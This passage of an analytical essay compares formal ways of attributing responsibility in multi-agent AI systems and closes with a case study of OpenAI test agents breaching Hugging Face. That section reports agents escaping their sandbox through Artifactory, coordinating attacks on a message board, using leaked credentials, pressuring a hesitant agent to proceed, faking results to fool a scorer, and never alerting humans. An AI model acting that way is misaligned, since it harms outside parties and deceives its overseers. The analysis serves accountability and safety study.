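In the experiment, the researchers knew every policy and all the hidden noise, and they searched through all the alternatives for causes of limited size. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) later replaced the full search with one that concentrates on promising alternatives. On three card games, it almost always estimated degrees of responsibility better than simpler searches. When the noise is unknown,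 their method draws many possible versions of it and averages the results. They found that a good estimate may then be impossible even with unlimited computing power, because the record of play does not reveal enough about the noise. Language-model agents are harder still, since nobody can write down their policies, so investigators have to approximate them by replaying real runs.

### Responsibility as a probability

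Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a formula specifically for agentic systems. By "provenance" they mean records detailed enough to show how each component contributed to an outcome and which party was behind it. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm | run) − Pr(harm | run without the party's decisions).

Suppose the clerk approved the invoice without reading it, but would have caught the forgery 60% of the time by reading it properly. The harm has a probability of 1 in the actual run and 0.4 if the clerk reads the invoice properly, so the clerk's κ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

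A contribution counts towards responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge this by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have anticipated, so a company cannot reduce its responsibility by avoiding safety tests. Responsibility must total 1. Each party's share is proportional to its κ, and any remainder goes to institutions, such as those that set standards or certify products.

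This formula is closer to what a court needs than the others because it combines causation with foreseeability and allocates the remainder. But κ is the but-for test expressed as a probability, so it has the same weakness as that test. With two payment orders, the loss is certain in the actual run and would still be certain without agent A's order. Agent A's maker therefore has a κ of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does agent B's.

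| Method | Each of three missed checks | Each of two payment orders |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| κ | 1 | 0 |

Neither maker is held responsible, even if each knew that its agent would pay forged invoices. Hu and colleagues include a rule meant to stop parties from hiding behind a system's complexity, but it applies only when κ is above 0. All of the responsibility goes to institutions, although either maker could have built in a check. Since Hu and colleagues hold institutions responsible only if they had the power to close the gap and failed to, nobody may be responsible. Some theorists have tried to prove that gaps of this kind are unavoidable.

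The result also depends on who made the agents. If one company had made both, removing its decisions would remove both orders, and its κ would be 1. Two companies can therefore have no responsibility for conduct that would make a single company fully responsible.

The obvious repair is to replace κ with the Shapley value and keep the foreseeability condition. When "without the party's decisions" means that the party behaves properly, κ is one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, the one in which the party is the last to switch from proper to actual behavior. The Shapley value also includes the case in which the other maker's order is absent, so it gives each maker 1/2.

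The formula also does not determine how much responsibility goes to institutions. If the clerk is the only party with a foreseeable contribution, a κ of 0.6 could mean 60% for the clerk and 40% for institutions. It could also mean 100% for the clerk, because any share is proportional to κ when there is only one party. With three missed checks, the κ values add up to 3 and have to be scaled down. The formula permits shares of 1/3 each, which would leave nothing for institutions, and shares of 1/4 each, which would leave them a quarter.

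Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" and do not claim that anyone can observe it directly. They want investigators to approximate it from logs, permissions and reruns. They would also divide responsibility into eight dimensions, including law, regulation and professional standards, with weights that each field sets for itself. They accept that people will disagree about the weights, and argue that it is better to disagree openly. That is a good reason to publish the weights, but the final percentages will still partly depend on which weights were chosen.

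### From a risky state to a blamed party

To show that their approach could work, Hu and colleagues trained software to watch agents and warn when a run was about to fail. The test sets included WebArena, in which agents do tasks on websites. The software sorted unfinished runs into states and gave each state a risk score. It predicted failures much better than chance and better than a language model without special training, and it gave some of its warnings early in the run.

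Hu and colleagues then use two of these states to assign responsibility. In the first, the agent had typed an unsuitable search query. This state had a risk score of 0.51 and occurred on average a quarter of the way through a run. They attribute it to the developer of the search skill, for not specifying what the skill should retrieve. In the second, the agent had left the site to search on Google. This state had a risk score of 0.434, and they attribute it to the platform operator, for not restricting where the agent could go. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing the combination, almost none to the user, and the rest to institutions, but do not put a number on any of these shares.

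The researchers linked each state to a party using their own map of who was in charge of what, not the data. They trained the software on records of each step, including what the agent observed, what it did and what result came back. They trained it to predict failures, not to work out who was at fault. The bad query could equally have come from a model that misunderstood the task, in which case the model company should explain it. To decide between these explanations, the researchers would have had to change the skill or the model and rerun the tasks.

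A high risk score also does not show that a state causes failure. One WebArena state with a score of 0.548 is labelled "explicit error message", and such a message usually appears after a problem has occurred. In a test with customer-service agents, a warning state covers runs where the agent refuses or passes on requests that are against company policy, such as adding insurance after booking. The task may then be likely to fail, even though the refusal may be what the company wanted. In addition, the software predicts failed tasks, whereas κ is about harm. The forged invoice would probably have counted as a successful task until the supplier complained.

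### What every method must be given

All of these formulas need a list of components, a standard of proper conduct and a model of what would have happened otherwise. People who disagree about a result often disagree about one of these inputs. Halpern considers this an advantage of formal models, because they make clear what the dispute is about.

The list determines which things can be identified as causes. In Halpern's example, smoking cannot be identified as the cause of a man's lung cancer if the model has no variable for smoking. Likewise, a model of the invoice case that omits the clerk's workload cannot show that the firm's quota contributed to the loss.

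The choice of what to list also changes the size of the shares. In the original case, one developer built both the reader agent and the payment agent, so if the list contains the three missed checks, the developer's Shapley share is 2/3 and the clerk's is 1/3. If it contains the two parties, each gets 1/2. Adding the forger to the list of missed checks gives each entry 1/4, so the forger has the same share as the clerk who didn't telephone. This is correct about causes, because the loss required both the forgery and the missed call, but few people would accept it as a division of blame.

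The standard of proper conduct determines what replaces a party's actual behaviour in the calculation. The clerk's κ was 0.6 because the calculation compared an unread approval with a careful reading. If the comparison were with a clerk who refused to approve anything, κ would be 1, because the payment could not have happened. If it were with a typical clerk who has five seconds for each invoice and catches 2% of forgeries, κ would be 0.02. Choosing between these comparisons is a judgement about role responsibility that must be made before the calculation starts. The labels in failure tests depend on similar judgements, such as Chen and colleagues' rule for faulting a checking agent.

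The model of what would have happened is the hardest to supply because statistics alone cannot provide it. Suppose that careful readers catch 60% of forgeries. Every forgery might have a 60% chance of being noticed, or careful readers might always notice crude forgeries, which make up 60% of the total, and never notice good ones. Both explanations fit the statistics. The clerk's κ is 0.6 under the first explanation, but under the second it is 1 if this forgery was crude and 0 if it was good. Triantafyllou and colleagues face the same problem in their card games, where models that match all the probabilities can still give different predictions of what a changed action would have done in a particular game. They solve it by assuming one family of models. An investigator in the invoice case could do better by examining the forged invoice or by showing it to a group of careful clerks to see how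 many notice.

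## How dividing a system can weaken responsibility

The list of components affects the shares of responsibility that a formula produces. It can also affect how much people blame the humans involved, even when their actions are unchanged. This is a problem for moral responsibility, and for legal responsibility wherever a jury decides. Some theorists argue that when many parts produce an outcome together, there may be nobody to hold responsible for it.

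### How people judge a divided system

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with about 690 people in the UK and the US. In most of the stories participants judged, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user, and the losses run to millions of dollars. Participants rated each actor from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that actor. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could blame one actor more without blaming another less.

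The stories differ in how much the AI decides. In the low-agency story, Brown orders the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the medium-agency story, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack. In the high-agency story, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself to seek money and to steal it.

Participants blamed Brown much more than the AI when he ordered the crime (86.8 for Brown, 47.5 for the AI), and blamed the AI more when it chose the crime after a vague order from him (medium agency; 73.8 for the AI, 49.7 for Brown). The ratings were almost the same when Brown confided in the AI (high agency), which suggests that people do not distinguish finely between different levels of user contribution.

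Participants do distinguish between humans and machines. In another experiment, an AI gave the vague order and Brown, a human, chose to hack the bank. Participants gave him an average blame score of 93.9, about 20 points more than they gave an AI for the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer that had not done enough security testing. Participants blamed the developer more (82.2) than the AI (68.5) or Brown (36.4). They gave about as much blame to a developer that had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway. Carro and Lagnado argue that these results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible. But Matthias argued that such blame would be unjust, not that people would stop assigning it, and a survey of who gets blamed cannot settle whether the blame is just.

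The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which took the login details and made the transfers. The table gives the average ratings. Where it shows two figures for the AI, the first is for the language model and the second for the tool.

| Story | User as cause | User's blame | AI as cause | AI's blame |
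|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the crime, undivided | 50.9 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| Same, without the campaign | 42.2 | 45.0 | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| AI chose the crime, developer added | 38.1 | 36.4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| AI chose the crime, divided | 25.0 | 28.2 | 68.7 / 78.4 | 69.9 / 79.3 |
| User ordered the crime, undivided | 82.0 | 86.8 | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| User ordered the crime, divided | 88.7 | 92.9 | 51.8 / 56.7 | 48.1 / 49.7 |

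When the AI had chosen the crime, dividing the AI lowered Brown's rating as a cause from 50.9 to 25.0 and his blame from 49.7 to 28.2. When Brown had ordered the crime, the division changed little. The description of the AI may affect people's judgement only when they have some doubt about the user's role.

The size of the fall is uncertain because Carro and Lagnado tested the two descriptions in separate experiments. The participants averaged 38 years old in one and 45 in the other. Brown also explains in court that he wanted the money for a political campaign in the undivided version, but not in the divided one. The table's second row is a fairer comparison because it comes from an earlier experiment whose story also left out this explanation. Against that row, Brown's ratings fall by about 17 points for both cause and blame, which is less than the original fall but still hard to attribute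 to chance. The effect of adding a developer also shrinks, to about 4 points for cause and 9 for blame, and could well be due to chance.

Dividing the AI also added technical detail about how it carried out the theft. The extra detail may have drawn attention away from Brown, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the division.

Carro and Lagnado report that dividing the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's score alone. The tool scored 78.4, almost as much as the undivided AI. Averaging the two scores, as their appendix describes, would give about 73.5. The division therefore changed the AI's rating much less than it changed Brown's.

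The other error is in the scores for how likely the loss would have been without Brown. The text gives his scores as 24.05 with the divided AI and 19.05 with the undivided one, but the tables show that these belong to the language model and the undivided AI. Brown's own scores were 31.4 with the divided AI and 41.0 with the undivided one. A lower score means that the loss was less likely without him, so participants, if anything, considered him more necessary in the divided-AI story, where they blamed him less. The but-for test therefore doesn't explain the lower blame.

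Brown makes the same request in both versions, so he cannot deserve both levels of blame. The lower one may be fairer, since asking software to make money is not obviously wrong. But a defendant can often choose how to describe a system, and a user's lawyer would have reason to explain the model and the tool at length. It is unclear whether this would also help a developer or a deployer, because no story included both a divided AI and a developer. Jurors who hear both sides for several days may be harder to influence than people who read a few paragraphs online.

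In the account that divided the system, most of the blame went to two pieces of software, which cannot pay compensation or suffer a penalty. If an incident report named the party behind each component, readers could at least consider whether that party was responsible.

### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

Suppose three managers at the firm vote by secret ballot on whether to require a phone call before the first payment to a new account. The majority decides. All three vote no, and the firm later pays a forger. Each manager can truthfully say that changing their own vote would have made no difference.

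In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) hold someone responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, they could have made sure it didn't happen, whatever the others did. This is stricter than the but-for test. If the managers had voted two to one against the telephone call, either of the two who voted no could have changed the result by voting yes, so both pass the but-for test. But no manager could have guaranteed a yes or a no, because each also needed a colleague's vote, so under Naumov and Tao's definition nobody is responsible for either result.

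Having the managers vote aloud in turn makes someone responsible only in some cases. If the first two disagree, the third can guarantee either result and is responsible for it. If the first two both vote no, the decision is settled before any manager could have guaranteed a yes, so no single manager is responsible.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, only one kind of yes-or-no procedure always avoids this gap. They call it an elected dictatorship because, however the decision unfolds, at some point one person can guarantee either outcome. For example, a dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee. If the committee votes, none of its members is responsible, but the dean is, because the dean could have settled the question either way. Who has this power can depend on what others have done, as with the third manager in the open vote.

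The proof uses the earliest point at which someone can guarantee an outcome. If that person can guarantee a no but not a yes, the decision can end in a no without anyone ever having been able to guarantee a yes, and nobody is responsible for that no. A procedure without gaps must therefore let that person guarantee either outcome.

The result is less exact when people lack information. If Bob draws one of two straws without knowing which is short, one choice would win, but he cannot know which. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a person responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this requirement, the procedures without gaps lie between a strict and a loose version of elected dictatorship. The result also fails for decisions with three options, since one person may be able to prevent any single option without being able to guarantee one.

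The theorem is less worrying for ordinary organisations than it sounds, because it requires somebody to be responsible whether the decision is yes or no. In Naumov and Tao's example of a nuclear launch, the President must authorise it and two officers must turn their keys together. If they launch the missiles, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. The gap appears only if there is no launch, because no one person could have guaranteed that the missiles would be launched.

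The forged invoice example works the same way if the reader agent, the payment agent and the clerk can each block a payment. This leaves no responsibility gap when the firm pays a forger, but it does leave one when the reader agent wrongly rejects a genuine invoice, because nobody could have guaranteed the payment. A firm that fears fraud more than late payments may reasonably accept this. However, two of the three vetoes belong to software, and having a veto does not make software able to answer for the loss.

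Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, point out that the link to dictatorship holds only for the kinds of procedure theorists have studied. Many procedures have no responsibility gap when each person acts once, in a fixed order, and only some outcomes are bad. In one example, a dance team has one woman, Ann, and two men, and needs a woman and a man in the same colour. If all three choose their costumes separately, none can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible.

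The order of decisions does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner sentenced to death receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, neither could have guaranteed clemency alone, and reversing the order leaves the same gap in responsibility.

An organisation could also avoid gaps by giving one person the final say, for example by letting the firm's clerk approve or reject every payment. But the theorem requires only that the person have power and information, not enough time to use them. A clerk with five seconds per invoice would meet these conditions and still be in a moral crumple zone.

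Some of the gaps come from the definition itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 would be enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first. If A dumps its pollutant and B does not, the fish die, yet nobody is responsible under this definition, because B might have killed them anyway. A court would have no difficulty holding A responsible, because A killed the fish, whatever B might have done.

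### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim about AI. They argue that once AI agents in certain systems are autonomous enough, no legitimate way of dividing responsibility for some outcomes exists. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** an actor has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
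- **Foreseeability:** an actor's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given the outcome, based on its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

Here, an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one human and one AI agent. In a hospital, for instance, one agent diagnoses, another recommends a treatment, and a doctor reviews the recommendation and gives new information to the first agent.

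The proof also assumes that each AI agent acts partly as its supervisor would want and partly on its own policy, that the feedback settles into one stable pattern, and that an actor has some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when its action affects that outcome. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop, and n the number of humans and AI agents in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee what it produces with a probability above 1 − Λ, so

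total responsibility ≤ n × (1 − Λ).

Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold, called the accountability horizon, is about 0.67 in a loop of three. If Λ is 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so the total is at most 0.6 and at least 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three worked examples crosses the threshold as first described. The hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 and a financial trading system has 0.621. The theorem does not apply to the third, a system that drafts policy for elected officials, because it has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only when they raise its agents' autonomy to 0.7, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also ran the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found the threshold where they expected it. They acknowledge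 that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

### Whether a court needs the axioms

The foreseeability axiom is the hardest to accept. Suppose two careless drivers collide, and each could have foreseen a 5% chance of a crash. Under the axiom, neither can have a share above 5%, so at least 90% of the responsibility belongs to nobody, even though the example involves no AI or feedback loop. In negligence law, foreseeability helps to decide whether someone is liable at all, but it does not limit their share to the probability they could have foreseen. The Miami jury gave Tesla 33% of the fault without having to find that Tesla could have foreseen a 33% chance of that crash.

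The two drivers are also a problem for Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their proof requires the actors' foresight to add up to at least 1, which they infer from the NESS condition for causes. That condition concerns what was necessary for an outcome, not how well anyone could predict it.

The axioms can conflict over rare outcomes even without any autonomous AI. Common outcomes cause the opposite difficulty, because the limit of 1 − Λ may not hold for them. If a trading system loses money on nine days out of ten, everyone involved can predict a loss with 90% confidence, however little they understand the agents. The limit does not account for how common the outcome is, although a related formula in the appendix does.

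Courts do not need completeness in this form either. If two companies are jointly liable, each is liable for the whole loss, so their shares add up to 2. Under this rule, a court can compensate a victim fully before it divides the loss, although Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the rule to support completeness. The companies' contributions to each other do add up to the whole loss, but foresight does not cap them. Courts also leave some losses with the victim because nobody was at fault.

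The attributability axiom is closer to ordinary law, though employers can be liable for wrongs that only their employees committed. The greater problem is that the proof uses the axiom to exclude everyone outside the loop, on the grounds that their actions do not affect what the loop produces. But a firm that connected the agents and a developer who wrote their prompts clearly do affect it. If the model includes them, the limit on total responsibility no longer follows.

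Non-vacuity is too weak, because it requires somebody to have a substantial share of the responsibility but allows an AI agent to be that somebody. Two of the three members of the hospital loop are software. If all three could foresee a patient's death equally well, a "legitimate" division could give two thirds of the responsibility to the software, and the patient's family would get nothing from that share. A regulator would need at least one person or organisation that can explain the death, compensate the family or change the system.

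The threshold also rises with the number of agents in the loop, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten, so a company could bring a highly autonomous system below it by adding agents. This is odd because the problem of many hands suggests that adding agents makes accountability harder.

The theorem is therefore a poor guide to when courts or regulators will have no one left to hold liable. It makes more sense as a warning about moral blame, because a person working in a fast loop with agents whose reasoning is hidden may foresee very little. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that agents should not adapt to a reviewer's responses within the same round of decisions, which seems sensible even without the proof.

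### Sound parts and a faulty whole

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a more modest argument for looking at the whole system, one that does not depend on a threshold. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, they argue that making each agent behave well is not enough to make the group behave well. They call a system responsible if it stays in agreement with human values while pursuing its goals, in ways that people can measure and trace. This definition sets a standard for the system's behaviour and does not determine who is to blame or liable.

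In one of the paper's examples, several self-driving cars receive the message "slow down due to road conditions" and each interprets it differently. The paper also cites research in which adding more capable agents made the group's results worse. It reviews ten uses of agentic AI systems, including software development and financial trading, and judges that none had support for security against attack. It calls for human moderators to handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases, and AI moderators to handle routine operation.

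The invoice case supports their main point. The two agents and the clerk could each pass a test of their own work, and the firm would still pay the forger.

An investigation should therefore continue even after every part has passed its test. But this is no reason to hold "the system" responsible for the loss, since a system has no money and cannot explain itself. Somebody still has to answer for how the parts work together, and there are several ways to decide who.

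Responsibility can be shared among a group. Jiang and Naumov describe the usual method as blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome together. After the unanimous secret ballot, any two of the managers form such a group, because two votes would have been enough. No manager can then avoid blame by arguing that one vote made no difference. Jiang and Naumov warn that group responsibility can create a "circle of blame", in which each member points to the others. Under joint liability, the victim at least doesn't have to wait for the members to agree on who is to blame.

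Another approach, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, is to hold someone responsible for setting things up so that nobody would be responsible. If a reviewer fails to review a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned to review it, the programme chair is responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people act once each, in a fixed order, and the outcome is bad, at least one of them is responsible at some level between the first and the nth. For example, one person may be responsible for the fact that another could not be held responsible.

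At higher levels, this becomes a weak basis for blame. But the second level is very useful for agentic systems, because somebody usually chose which agents to connect and which checks to leave out. If the firm used a secret ballot to decide about telephone calls, whoever chose that procedure bears some responsibility, even if none of the voters does.

This works only if the investigation goes back far enough. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. Their model begins at the light, when the lorry can no longer stop, so only the driver in front is responsible. If it began a minute earlier, it could include the lorry driver's choice to follow closely. Similarly, an investigation that begins when the forged invoice arrives leaves out the firm's decision that one approval was enough.

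Responsibility for the design is weakest when agents from different companies meet during a run, because nobody planned that combination. Each deployer still decided whether its agent could interact with unfamiliar agents and what it could do on their advice. Those decisions may be enough to call a deployer careless, but they do not show how much of a particular loss each deployer should bear.

Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty because the law specifies in advance who must pay. The victim does not have to show who foresaw the harm, and no share of responsibility is left unassigned, like the share that the provenance formula gives to institutions. A company that must pay no matter which component failed also gains little from describing its system as a long list of components.

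But strict liability cannot establish who deserves blame, and its value depends on which party the law holds liable. A small deployer may be unable to pay without insurance, while a large developer may have had no control over how the deployer used its agent. The rule must also cover the loss, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover the firm's loss of 40,000 dollars.

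## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, part by part

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The breach is unusually well documented, which makes it a useful case for dividing a system into agents, messages, environment and humans. OpenAI built the agents, set their task and ran the environment they were supposed to stay in. The agents, messages and environment mainly raise questions of causal responsibility, while the decisions of OpenAI's staff also raise questions of role responsibility.

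Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

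The investigators took no payment, but their independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well the company responded. Nearly all the evidence on those subjects comes from OpenAI.

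### From May to July

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI was doing with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file | Training |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the same service. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices | Training |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the service. An alert follows, but on-call staff let the run continue | Testing |
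| 4–7 July | The service breaks down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the agents' messages, and resumes the tests | Testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Testing |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in public data and posts them on the board | Testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out | Testing |
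| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | – |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates an alert, connects it to the breach and announces its involvement | Testing, which it stops |

OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though some secondary accounts say it was training them. The behaviour had begun in training, however. OpenAI says it trained the model behind most of the attack while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet. Agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of their environment, and during one training run they probed those limits more and more often. Training had therefore probably strengthened the behaviour that appeared in the tests.

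OpenAI's description of this model also changed. In July, OpenAI called it a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, OpenAI said that it had never intended to release it. The investigators' remit did not cover whether the model might have influenced later products, for example by generating training data for them.

### The agents

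OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

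Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they obtained the flags.

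Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents' reasoning and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

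OpenAI's version of the test verified only the flag and did not include the check that the agents had treated as a risk. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their recorded reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. At least one agent refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. The defence Anthropic could offer for Claude Mythos 5, that it had mistaken a real system for a simulation, is not available here.

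It is hard to trace the breach to one agent's decisive mistake. One agent started the main board, a second found the credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face, and a third was the first to run commands on its servers. But other agents had set up a different board five hours before the main one, and on 9 July two agents separately took control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. If one agent had stopped, another might well have taken its place, so possibly no single agent would count as a cause under the but-for test. The agents shared a model and working conditions, both of which OpenAI controlled.

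OpenAI could have made the attack less likely by withdrawing the 198 unsolved tasks or by letting agents report that a task seemed impossible. It already had the records to identify those tasks. But a test needs some unsolved tasks to show whether a new model is stronger than the last.

OpenAI could also have given the agents the harness and instructions that its customers get. In preliminary experiments after the breach, it found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task, though it does not say which model it tested. If the reduction applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would still have attacked, and one agent was enough to find the first way in. But most of the 700 joined an attack already under way, so if far fewer had started it, the others might never have joined.

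### The messages

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents put over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. It believes they got the idea of collaborating from training exercises in which it gave agents an official tool for working together.

Discoveries spread quickly on the board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

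It also lent authority to orders that no agent was entitled to give. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents later began to sign some messages cryptographically, after one had accidentally impersonated another. The signatures could show which agent had sent an order, but they did not give that agent the authority to issue it.

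Agents occasionally restrained one another on the board. One asked the others whether it could use somebody's email account to request access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Without the board, the attack would probably have been much smaller, but it might still have happened, since the same agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract data. That agent probably started looking for credentials because of a request on the board, though it might have thought of the idea by itself. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, which they could have kept doing without the board.

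OpenAI controlled the main channel, which ran through its own copy of Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages. It could have given each agent a separate copy or prevented agents from leaving anything there for others to read. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users from communicating, so its maker, JFrog, is hard to blame for the messages. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it erased the agents' message board only as a side effect, and they had a new one two days later.

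The surviving record is large but not entirely reliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain results that agents faked to try to deceive the scorer. All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to detect. Agents had also gained enough access to alter the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, although the investigators think the agents probably did not alter it.

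The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They could not rerun the main model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the breach. That was a sensible precaution, but it means that only OpenAI could allow such a test.

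### The environment

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could reach Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to fetch software. They got out through Artifactory by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had switched off its cyberattack filters, as Anthropic had for its tests, so OpenAI was relying on the sandboxes to contain the agents.

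Once outside, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name. Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI updated its public description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services.

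Several outsiders therefore controlled something that the agents used. JFrog had written the flawed software, some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed, and Modal's customer could have required a login. Hugging Face has since fixed weaknesses in how it processed datasets that strangers uploaded. It has also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion happened over a weekend, so faster alerts might have limited the damage.

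Removing the connection through Artifactory would have been more dependable than any of these changes. Agents can look for another account when one is locked, but without internet access they cannot use any outside account. OpenAI calls Artifactory the agents' main route out and removed it from this research environment after discovering the breach. It could have done so on 5 July, when its staff found that agents had taken control of the service. This would have stopped the agents from installing software through Artifactory and disrupted some tests, but OpenAI accepted that disruption two weeks later.

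### The humans at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff chose the tests, switched off the filters and gave some agents enough computing time to work for days. They also had several chances to notice the problem.

In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. When agents overloaded Artifactory a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

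OpenAI did not notice the attack, which Hugging Face detected and stopped. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach, and that OpenAI's Artifactory address appeared in its investigation. Establishing what had happened required records from both companies, as with the reader agent and the payment agent.

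It is therefore hard to say when "OpenAI" knew. Some employees knew about the board in May and others in June, while the leaders handling the July incident did not. Under Thompson's standard, the leaders' ignorance is a weak excuse if it was their job to make sure such warnings reached them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response.

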